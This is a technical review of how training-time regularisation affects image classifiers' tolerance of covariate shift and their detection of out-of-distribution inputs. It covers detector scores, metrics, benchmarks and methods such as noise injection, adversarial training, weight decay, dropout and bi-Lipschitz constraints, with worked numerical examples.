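# Regularisation for tolerating small input shifts and rejecting out-of-distribution inputs

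## Small shifts, unfamiliar inputs and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes after training on labelled examples. A classifier trained on clear photographs of cats and dogs might then be given a clear photograph of a dog, a blurred photograph of a dog, and a photograph of an aeroplane. The first resembles the training pictures and should be easy to classify. The second looks different from them, but "dog" is still the right answer. The third belongs to neither class, but an ordinary classifier will still label it "cat" or "dog" because it has no other outputs.

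The clear dog is in-distribution (ID), meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data. The blurred dog is an example of covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct labels unchanged. Noise, snow or a new camera can also cause covariate shift. The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, in which inputs belong to none of the training classes. Most current work reserves the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for such inputs. A classifier in use needs to tolerate covariate shift, by labelling the blurred dog correctly, and to reject inputs from new classes, by flagging the aeroplane instead of labelling it. Papers usually call tolerance "robustness" or "OOD generalisation" and rejection "OOD detection", so "OOD" can refer to either kind of shift, depending on the paper.

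Regularisation methods aim to improve a model's tolerance of small shifts, its rejection of unfamiliar inputs, or both. Regularisation here means any change to the loss, labels, data or weights during training that constrains the model beyond fitting its training examples. Examples include penalising large weights, distorting the training pictures, and training the model to be uncertain on a separate set of unfamiliar pictures. The definition excludes "post-hoc" methods, which only process a trained model's outputs, although nearly every experiment on rejection combines regularisation with a post-hoc method.

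Covariate shift and semantic shift are harder to separate than the example suggests. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), and semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y). They add that a change in P(Y) also changes P(X). An aeroplane, for example, is a new class and also looks unlike a cat. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat the shifts as separate axes and define semantic shift with P(X) held fixed. This is an idealisation, because photographs of a new class such as aeroplanes also change P(X). Real test sets mix the two shifts, so a detector that appears to recognise new classes may be responding to a different camera.

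Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers agreed that semantic shift makes an input OOD but did not agree about covariate shift. Some benchmarks left out shifted inputs from familiar classes, and others counted them as OOD. The convention since then has been to judge an input by its label, so a classifier should accept a blurred image of a dog because it still shows a dog. Researchers still dispute whether some shifted inputs should be rejected too.

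### From logits to a detector score

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, stacks of layers that each transform the previous layer's output. The second-to-last layer produces the features, a list of numbers (512 in one common small network) that represents the image within the network. The last layer converts the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

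Suppose the cat-and-dog model also has a class for rabbits, and a picture yields logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.07 if the picture shows a dog and 3.07 if it shows a cat.

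This loss contains no term for blur or for aeroplanes. It also keeps falling as the logits grow. Doubling them to (8, 2, 0) keeps the classes in the same order, but raises the dog's probability to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.07 to 0.003. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the network's predictions more extreme on pictures it already classifies correctly, and nothing in the loss limits this effect to familiar pictures.

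To reject an input, an operator needs a detector score, a number computed from the logits or features and compared with a threshold. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), 0.936 in the example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, after observing that networks tend to give lower maximum probabilities to misclassified and unfamiliar examples than to correctly classified ones. They warned against taking the probability literally, since their classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise an average probability of 91%. Most real digits scored even higher, so comparing scores worked better than relying on any single score. MSP remains the standard baseline ten years later.

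### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

The table gives invented MSP scores for twenty familiar pictures and five unfamiliar ones. Its last two columns show the share of each group that passes if the operator accepts every picture with that score or higher.

| Score | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 45% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 45% | 20% |
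| 0.93 | 6 | 0 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The usual threshold is the score at which 95% of ID inputs pass, here 0.80. An operator can choose it using only familiar data, which matters because nobody has samples of every unfamiliar input that might appear. Two of the five unfamiliar pictures also pass at 0.80, so the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is 40%. Lower is better.

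AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random familiar input a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. The pictures in the table form 100 such pairs, and the familiar picture has the higher score in 83 of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's first tests, MSP reached 95% when a classifier of everyday objects was given photographs of scenes, and 85% when a classifier of handwritten digits was given typeset letters.

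Papers use the name FPR95 for two different metrics. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that some papers treat ID inputs as the "positive" class and others treat OOD inputs as positive. Under the second definition, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the *unfamiliar* ones. In the table, that means rejecting everything at 0.97 or below, which gives 55% instead of 40%. Even the central benchmarks differ. *OpenOOD* (2022) took ID as positive, while its successor, version 1.5, takes OOD as positive. More recently, *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of ID samples misclassified as OOD. AUROC is the same either way. Below, FPR95 means the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted.

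Both metrics are also unaffected by how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in a hundred is unfamiliar and the detector in the table processes 10,000 inputs with its threshold at 0.80. It flags 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one flagged input in nine is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. Most later comparisons use AUROC as their main metric.

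### Energy and distance scores

MSP throws away information. Add 10 to every logit in the example, giving (14, 11, 10), and the probabilities do not move, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level. The energy of an input is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

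E(x) = −log(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = −log 58.3 = −4.07

With 10 added to each logit, the energy becomes −14.07. (The general formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, since training on cross-entropy pushes down the energy of the training examples. The logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit, which for the original logits is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two signals partly cancel in MSP. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on everyday objects gave an object from its training classes and a house number nearly equal MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, but clearly different energies, −11.19 and −7.11.

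Switching from MSP to energy cut that network's average FPR95 across six unfamiliar datasets from 51% to 33%. On texture images, however, AUROC dropped from 88.5% to 85.2% even though FPR95 improved. One of the six datasets consisted of resized images, which later benchmark designers dropped because visible artefacts made them too easy to spot.

Other detectors work on the features and measure how far an input lies from the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how features spread around their means. The score of an input with features f(x) is

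M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The inverse covariance gives a deviation less weight in directions where training features vary widely and more weight where they hardly vary. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance for every class.

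Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real features and found that it failed. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length one, measures the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example (with k = 50 for a ten-class problem), and rejects the input if that distance is too large. On one network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 58% for MSP, 38% for both energy and Mahalanobis distance, and 29% for nearest-neighbour distance.

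The same experiment suggests that training can improve detection. When Sun and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class examples together, FPR95 under the nearest-neighbour score fell from 29% to 11%, and accuracy on familiar pictures rose slightly. The comparison somewhat favours the contrastive loss, because that model trained for 500 passes over the data and the other for 100. Still, a detector score is computed from logits or features that training produces, so its quality depends on training.

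### Test data

Most of the evidence comes from the CIFAR and ImageNet image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 is similar but has 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR experiments take less compute, so researchers usually test new methods there first, but a method that works on CIFAR may not work on ImageNet.

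*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual test of tolerance. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. The paper also introduced CIFAR-10-C, which is built the same way. These benchmarks measure average accuracy under ordinary damage, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker can tailor to the model. The summary figure, mean corruption error (mCE), divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios, so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, still a common test model, scored 76.7. Most of that improvement came from its better accuracy on clean images, since corruption raised its error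 by about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions. A model trained on them can score well without any general tolerance, since earlier work had found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur does not prepare it for others. A similar problem arises in rejection when a method trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs. If the training and test outliers share classes, the model only has to learn those classes as extra categories.

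The first OpenOOD benchmark had this flaw. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the revision that most current comparisons use, requires that outliers for training, validation and testing have no classes in common. For CIFAR, it takes training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, after removing everything that overlapped with the CIFAR classes or the test outliers. It also sets aside validation images for tuning a detector's settings, whereas several well-known earlier papers tuned on the test images. Sets with no classes in common can still look alike, however, and the CIFAR training outliers come from the same parent collection as one of the test sets, Tiny ImageNet.

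OpenOOD v1.5 sorts its test outliers into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which plainly do not.

| Familiar data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet-21K classes), NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O |

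Zhang and colleagues divided the outlier sets for CIFAR by content. The near-OOD sets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far-OOD sets show digits, patterns or scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its outlier sets by how hard existing detectors found them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means that a set was difficult for the detectors of 2023. Sets with less similar content are not always easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, MSP reached an AUROC of 80% on the near-OOD sets and 78% on the far-OOD sets. On ImageNet it did better on the far-OOD sets, as expected, with 85% against 76% on the near-OOD sets. Energy improved on MSP on ImageNet only for far-OOD inputs, and Mahalanobis distance in its original form reached just 55% on near-OOD inputs, where guessing would give 50%.

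A hard near-OOD set is also easy to build incorrectly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a tempting shortcut, which is to take a training class that resembles the others and relabel it "OOD" for the test. The detector has already learned to treat that class as in-distribution. One such set-up gave an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing; when the class was removed before training, the same detector reached 0.911. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that the usual practice of taking outliers from a separate dataset causes this error.

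However, out-of-distribution images taken from a separate dataset can differ from the familiar ones in style as well as class, and a detector can exploit the style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set. It identifies 655 that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, and people had already mistaken them for members of the listed classes. No combination of classifier and detector got FPR95 below 51%. The test is extreme by construction, but the result suggests that part of the success on older sets may come from differences of source.

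### Full-spectrum testing

Standard tests of rejection use only clean familiar pictures and unfamiliar ones, so a detector can reject every blurred picture of a familiar object without lowering its score. Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced full-spectrum testing, which uses four groups of inputs: ordinary familiar, covariate-shifted familiar (such as a blurred dog), near-OOD and far-OOD. A good detector accepts the first two groups and rejects the others.

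In one of their benchmarks, a model learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays in a single regional image bank. Chest X-rays from other hospitals count as shifted familiar inputs, bone X-rays and CT scans as near-OOD, and everyday photographs as far-OOD. Another benchmark starts from handwritten digits and treats SVHN's house numbers as shifted but familiar, because they also show the digits 0 to 9. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the same house numbers are far-OOD. Whether a classifier should accept an input therefore depends on the classes it is meant to recognise and cannot be decided from the picture alone.

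Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to ImageNet. They add three sets of shifted images to the clean familiar test images and count them all as ID. The first set is 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The second is ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in other visual styles, and the third is ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of ordinary photographs. The unfamiliar sets do not change, so any change in the score comes from the shifted familiar images.

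The invented scores from earlier show the effect. If we add twenty blurred pictures of cats and dogs to the familiar side, with ten scoring 0.93, five 0.80 and five 0.62, the detector rejects a quarter of them at the old threshold of 0.80. Accepting 95% of the forty familiar pictures means lowering the threshold to 0.62, which lets in three of the five unfamiliar ones instead of two. FPR95 rises from 40% to 60% and AUROC falls from 83% to 74%, though the detector hasn't changed. Real detectors are affected similarly, and most lose more than ten points of AUROC on ImageNet's near-OOD sets.

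Full-spectrum AUROC measures only acceptance, so a model that accepts a blurred dog but labels it "cat" gets full credit despite failing to tolerate the shift. Judging a training method on both tolerance and rejection therefore also requires measuring its classification accuracy on the shifted images.

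## Weight decay, noise, dropout and adversarial training

The cross-entropy loss doesn't prevent a small change to an image from causing a large change in the logits. The oldest regularisation methods are meant to make the output change slowly as the input moves away from a training example. Input noise, gradient penalties and adversarial training do this directly, while weight decay and dropout influence it less directly, by acting on the weights and features.

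A bound on how fast the logits can change shows why flatness should help with small shifts. Suppose no logit can change by more than L per unit of distance between two inputs, and a clear picture of a dog gives "dog" a lead of m over the next class. Shifting the picture by a distance d can lower the dog logit by at most Ld and raise another by at most Ld, so the label stays the same whenever d < m/(2L). With logits of 4 for dog and 1 for cat, the lead is 3, and with L = 0.5 the label can't change at any distance below 3. Halving L doubles that distance if the lead stays the same, but halving every logit halves both L and m, which leaves the distance unchanged. To increase the distance, a method therefore has to reduce L by a larger factor than it reduces m.

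### Noise on the inputs

The simplest method adds fresh Gaussian noise ε to each training input, with mean zero and variance σ² on every pixel. If the noise is small, the network's output is approximately

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε + ½εᵀHε

Here J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes, with one entry for each pair of output and pixel, and H holds the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Now put this into the squared loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε vanish because the noise has mean zero, and squared terms average to σ²:

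E|f(x + ε) − y|² ≈ |f(x) − y|² + σ²‖J‖² + σ² Σₖ (fₖ(x) − yₖ) tr Hₖ

The second term penalises the sum of the squared slopes. The third multiplies the network's errors by its curvature. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the third term vanishes at this level of approximation. The function that minimises the ordinary squared loss predicts the average target for each input, so its errors there average to zero, and a little noise moves the minimum only slightly. Training with noise is therefore equivalent, at this level of approximation, to ordinary training plus a slope penalty of strength σ².

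For the line f(x) = 3x and σ = 0.1, the noise adds 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the loss, and the formula is exact because a line has no curvature. For f(x) = x² at x = 0 with a target of 0, the slope and the error are both zero, so the formula gives an added loss of zero. The true added loss is 3σ⁴, which is a negligible 0.0003 at σ = 0.1 but 3 at σ = 1. The approximation therefore holds only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the function bends. Bishop's cancellation also requires a flexible model and enough data for errors to average out around each input. A large network with few examples near x may not meet these conditions.

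Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which changes the penalty. For two classes, the same expansion gives a slope term of ½σ²p(1 − p)|∇z|², where z is the difference between the two logits and p is the probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.06 when p is 0.936 and about 0.003 when p is 0.997. Small noise therefore penalises the slope only weakly around pictures the network already classifies confidently, and the number of such pictures grows as cross-entropy training continues.

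### Gradient penalties and adversarial training

A trainer can also compute the slopes and add their squared size to the loss, with a coefficient that sets the strength. This avoids the randomness of noise and lets the trainer choose whether to penalise the slope of every logit, of the correct class's logit, or of the loss. It takes more compute per step because training has to differentiate a derivative.

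Noise and Jacobian penalties average over all directions in which an input can move, whereas an attacker can choose the worst one. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ moves it a distance of about 55σ. An output with gradient g changes by only about σ|g| under this noise, because most of the movement is in directions that barely affect the output. A step of the same length along the gradient changes it by about 55σ|g|.

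Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst direction. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is a search for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to classify the changed image correctly. Training approximates the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point and takes several small steps that increase the loss, projecting the result back within the limit after each one. Each step needs an extra pass through the network.

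The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a faster version that changes each pixel by ε in a single step. If the loss were exactly linear over that distance, the inner maximum would equal the clean loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. One-step adversarial training is therefore close to a gradient penalty. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) also observe this in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*.

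The comparison of these methods used handwritten digits with a meaningless block attached above or below each digit. The table gives a small network's accuracy on clean pictures and under two 20-step attacks, one limiting the total length of the change and the other limiting the change to each pixel.

| Training | Clean | Total length limited | Each pixel limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
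| FGSM adversarial training | 99.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 99.0% | 92.8% | 28.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 94.6% | 83.5% | 21.1% |
| Energy-slope penalty | 93.1% | 85.4% | 29.4% |

One-step training gave no protection against the per-pixel attack, presumably because the loss is far from linear over such a large change. The explicit penalties protected the network but lowered clean accuracy by four to six points, while adversarial training barely lowered it.

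Yang, Akhtar and colleagues propose the method in the last row. They argue that the usual input-gradient penalty flattens only the logit of the labelled class and leaves the others unconstrained. Their version penalises the slope of log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)), the negative of the energy score from the previous section. On CIFAR-100, it left clean accuracy at 58.6% and raised accuracy under a weak attack from 37% to 47%, while the input-gradient penalty reached 41%. Under an attack five times as large, accuracy was 5% with standard training, 6% with the input-gradient penalty and 15% with their method. They still recommend adversarial training for defending against attacks when there is enough compute for it.

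These gains apply to small, tailored changes. Fog or a new camera can alter most pixels by far more than the budget ε, so accuracy inside the budget does not settle how a model will do on ImageNet-C. The min-max objective also contains only familiar pictures, each with its correct label, and places no condition on the aeroplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier. (Detection figures for adversarially trained ResNet-50s appear under "Comparisons across training recipes and detectors".)

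### Weight decay and the best ridge penalty

Weight decay adds (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where w stands for all the weights. Each training step multiplies the weights by slightly less than one before applying the usual update. In a linear model the weights are the slopes, so weight decay is a slope penalty. In a deep network, smaller weights do not always give a flatter function, because the slope depends on the product of many layers and normalisation layers can cancel a change in the scale of the weights before them.

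Ridge regression is the linear case of weight decay, and it is simple enough that we can derive the best penalty under covariate shift. It chooses coefficients b to minimise |y − Xb|²/n + λ|b|², where X holds p features for each of n training examples and y holds their targets. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) studied which λ gives the lowest error when the test inputs have a different covariance matrix, Σ₀, from the training inputs, but the relation between inputs and targets stays the same. They take the limit as n and p grow with a fixed ratio φ = p/n.

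Suppose first that the true coefficients β are random and favour no direction. The best penalty is then

λ* = φ / SNR

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the total variance of the coefficients divided by the variance of the noise in the targets. With 500 features, 1,000 examples and an SNR of 5, λ* is 0.1. Σ₀ does not appear in the formula, so a trainer could tune the penalty on familiar data and it would still be the best one after the shift. Patil and colleagues call this kind of signal unrealistic, since real coefficients usually do favour some directions.

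For fixed coefficients, the answer depends on φ. With fewer features than examples (φ < 1), the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative. With more features than examples it can be. If the training features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the condition for a negative λ* works out as

βᵀΣ₀β > v ( |β|² + (φ/(φ − 1))³ τ² )

where v is the average variance of the test features and τ² is the variance of the noise. The left side measures how much test inputs vary along the direction that determines the target. Take |β|² = 1, v = 1, τ² = 0.05 and twice as many features as examples. The right side is then 1 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.4, so the best penalty is negative if test inputs vary more than 1.4 times as much along β as they do on average.

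Ridge regression with more features than examples shrinks its coefficients even at λ = 0, because it uses the smallest coefficients that fit the data. In this example, they recover on average only half of β. This underestimate causes larger errors if the test inputs vary more along β. A negative penalty (λ < 0) offsets some of the shrinkage but increases sensitivity to noise.

Patil and colleagues found the same tendency when they used ridge regression to predict the numerical value of handwritten digits. The best λ was 1.03 with all digits in the test set, 0.48 without the 4s, 0.00 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. This shift changes which digits appear, so it is a poor proxy for blur.

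These results show that a larger shift does not always call for a stronger penalty. They are less help in choosing the penalty's strength, because the best λ depends on the test distribution, which the trainer does not know, except in the case with no favoured direction. The theory also does not cover unfamiliar inputs, since it assumes that every test input has a correct target.

### Smaller weight decay and ISH

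There is little evidence on how weight decay affects the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, observed that a weight decay of 0.000005, one twentieth of the usual 0.0001 for a ResNet-50, improved detection when they fine-tuned that network on ImageNet. They mention this in a single sentence while describing the settings for their method, Intermediate Tensor Shaping (ISH), and their main comparison does not separate the effect of the lower weight decay from that of ISH.

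ISH builds on SCALE, a post-hoc detector from the same paper. For each picture, SCALE adds up all the features in the second-to-last layer and divides by the sum of the largest 15% of them. The result, r, tends to be higher for familiar pictures, because their totals are less concentrated in a few features. SCALE multiplies the features by eʳ before computing the energy score, which widens the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Classification accuracy didn't change, because SCALE multiplies all of a picture's features by the same number.

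ISH uses the same factor during training. In an ordinary update, each picture's contribution to the change in the last layer's weights is proportional to its features. ISH multiplies those features by eʳ in this calculation only, and leaves the network's predictions as they were. For example, two training pictures might each have features that sum to 100. If the largest features contribute 50 in the first picture, r = 2 and the factor is 7.4. If they contribute 60 in the second, r = 1.67 and the factor is 5.3. The first picture then has about 1.4 times as much influence as the second, all else being equal. This is meant to concentrate training on the most typical familiar pictures, and it requires no unfamiliar ones.

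Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with ISH for 10 passes over ImageNet and ran a control with 10 extra passes of ordinary training. All three rows use SCALE as the detector.

| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 passes | 81.4% | 96.5% | 76.1% |
| Standard, 100 passes | 82.7% | 96.2% | 76.8% |
| ISH, 90 + 10 passes | 84.0% | 96.8% | 76.7% |

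About half of the near-OOD improvement over the original network came from training for longer. The other 1.3 points came from ISH, and possibly in part from the smaller weight decay. ISH takes little compute and barely reduced accuracy, but the comparison measured accuracy only on clean pictures, so it does not show whether ISH affects tolerance to small input shifts.

### Dropout

Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability q at every training step and divides the surviving features by 1 − q, so that the average stays the same. This is noise inside the network, and for a linear output w·a with squared loss its effect has an exact formula:

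E[loss] = (w·a − y)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²aⱼ²

The second term is a form of weight decay that penalises a weight more when its feature is more active. Suppose two features both equal 1, the target is 1 and q is 0.5. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one feature and 0.5 if it is split equally. Dropout therefore favours spreading the weight over several features, which should help if blur destroys one of them.

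Dropout is normally turned off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the same picture through the network many times and averaging the probabilities. Each pass uses a different random subset of features, so this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, approximates an ensemble of networks. Suppose four passes on an aeroplane give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.15. Each pass is confident, with an MSP of at least 0.85, but because the passes disagree, the average is only 0.525. However, nothing in training makes the passes disagree about aeroplanes, and they all share one set of weights, so they may well make the same mistake.

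*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison, tested Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and other methods on increasingly distorted images and on images from unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy and calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right) both fell as the distortion grew. Good calibration on clean data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Ensembles of independently trained networks performed best overall, ahead of dropout, and five members were often enough.

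Later results on dropout and detection are mixed. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) found that averaging 30 dropout passes detected unseen classes better than the ordinary softmax score did, especially at lower severity levels, where the unseen classes are easier to recognise. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) found that MSP with Monte Carlo dropout did best on average across four kinds of medical image, but its advantage varied with the dataset and the type of shift.

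The number of classes may explain part of this variation. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They ran Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per picture and report a trade-off that depends on the number of classes.

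The dropout setting they chose for training also varied with the number of classes, at least in one type of network. They chose it separately for each detector score, using validation images. For the energy score on a convolutional network, they chose dropout under all three of their training methods with 10 or 20 classes, under one with 100 classes, and under none with 200. A fine-tuned vision transformer did not follow this pattern. All its scores did better with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and better without it on the 20 merged classes and Tiny ImageNet. The merged classes contain the same pictures as CIFAR-100, so on those pictures dropout helped only with the larger number of classes. The validation images were all familiar, so these choices reflect how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones and may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

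### Flatness and unfamiliar inputs

A limit on a function's slope restricts how much the output can change between two inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the output changes at all. Rejection depends on unfamiliar inputs getting different scores from familiar ones. A function that gives every input the same output satisfies any slope limit, yet its AUROC is 50%.

Suppose one class sits at −1 on a line and another at +1, and the classifier's logit difference is kx. With k = 2, the classifier gives the +1 class a probability of 0.88 for a familiar input at +1 and 0.99995 for an unfamiliar input at +5. Flattening the function to k = 0.5 lowers these to 0.62 and 0.92. The classifier is still more confident about the unfamiliar input, so no minimum probability can reject it while accepting the familiar one.

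Flattening can also remove information. Suppose inputs have a second coordinate that is the same for both familiar classes, and unfamiliar inputs differ from them only in that coordinate. The classifier does not need this coordinate to fit the labels, so a slope penalty or weight decay pushes its weight towards zero. A random initial weight might have given unfamiliar inputs different logits, but enough regularisation removes that difference. Real networks are more complicated, but these penalties still push them to ignore directions that do not help separate the known classes.

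In a small experiment, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different slope penalties and used CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. They report AUROC for two scores, one based on a single class's logit and the other on all the logits.

| Training | CIFAR-100, one logit | CIFAR-100, all logits | SVHN, one logit | SVHN, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
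| Standard | 0.218 | 0.511 | 0.163 | 0.531 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.345 | 0.538 | 0.419 | 0.570 |
| Energy-slope penalty | 0.372 | 0.507 | 0.339 | 0.570 |
| Energy-slope penalty, faster version | 0.378 | 0.510 | 0.470 | 0.590 |

The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but the results are weak. With all the logits, no penalty raised AUROC above 0.59, and on CIFAR-100 the energy-slope penalty made almost no difference. With a single logit, every AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector more often than not ranked an unfamiliar picture as more familiar than a familiar one.

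The single-logit columns can also be read the opposite way. A score with an AUROC of 0.163 separates the two groups well but in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 0.837. Ordinary CIFAR classifiers usually score well above chance, so the direction of the score may differ from the usual convention. If so, the faster energy-slope penalty reduced the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.837 to 0.530 and for CIFAR-100 from 0.782 to 0.622, as one would expect if flattening hides useful differences. The experiment shows that the same kind of penalty can make a network clearly more resistant to small attacks and still leave it close to chance at detecting unfamiliar images, but one experiment with such odd baselines cannot establish that flatness harms rejection. A method meant to help with both would also need to keep different inputs apart, which the two-sided distance constraints in the next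 section are meant to do.

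## Spectral normalisation and distances between inputs

A network that discards directions irrelevant to the known classes can map an unfamiliar input onto the features of a known class, which is called feature collapse. Suppose each picture is described by two coordinates, with cats near (−1, 0), dogs near (1, 0) and an aeroplane at (1, 5). A network that keeps only the first coordinate, h(x) = x₁, can classify every cat and dog correctly, but it gives the aeroplane the feature value 1, the same as a typical dog. Any detector score computed from the features is the same for both, so no threshold can separate them.

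Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate feature collapse in a trained network in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a classifier on two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. An ordinary network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a marked point well away from both clusters landed on top of one of them. A network with a two-sided distance constraint kept the points roughly in their original arrangement.

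That constraint is called bi-Lipschitz. It requires, for every pair of inputs,

K_L |x₁ − x₂| ≤ |h(x₁) − h(x₂)| ≤ K_U |x₁ − x₂|

with K_L greater than zero. The upper bound is the slope limit of the previous section applied to features, so a small shift in the input can move the features only a little. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The aeroplane above is 5 units from the dog, so their features would have to differ by at least 5K_L.

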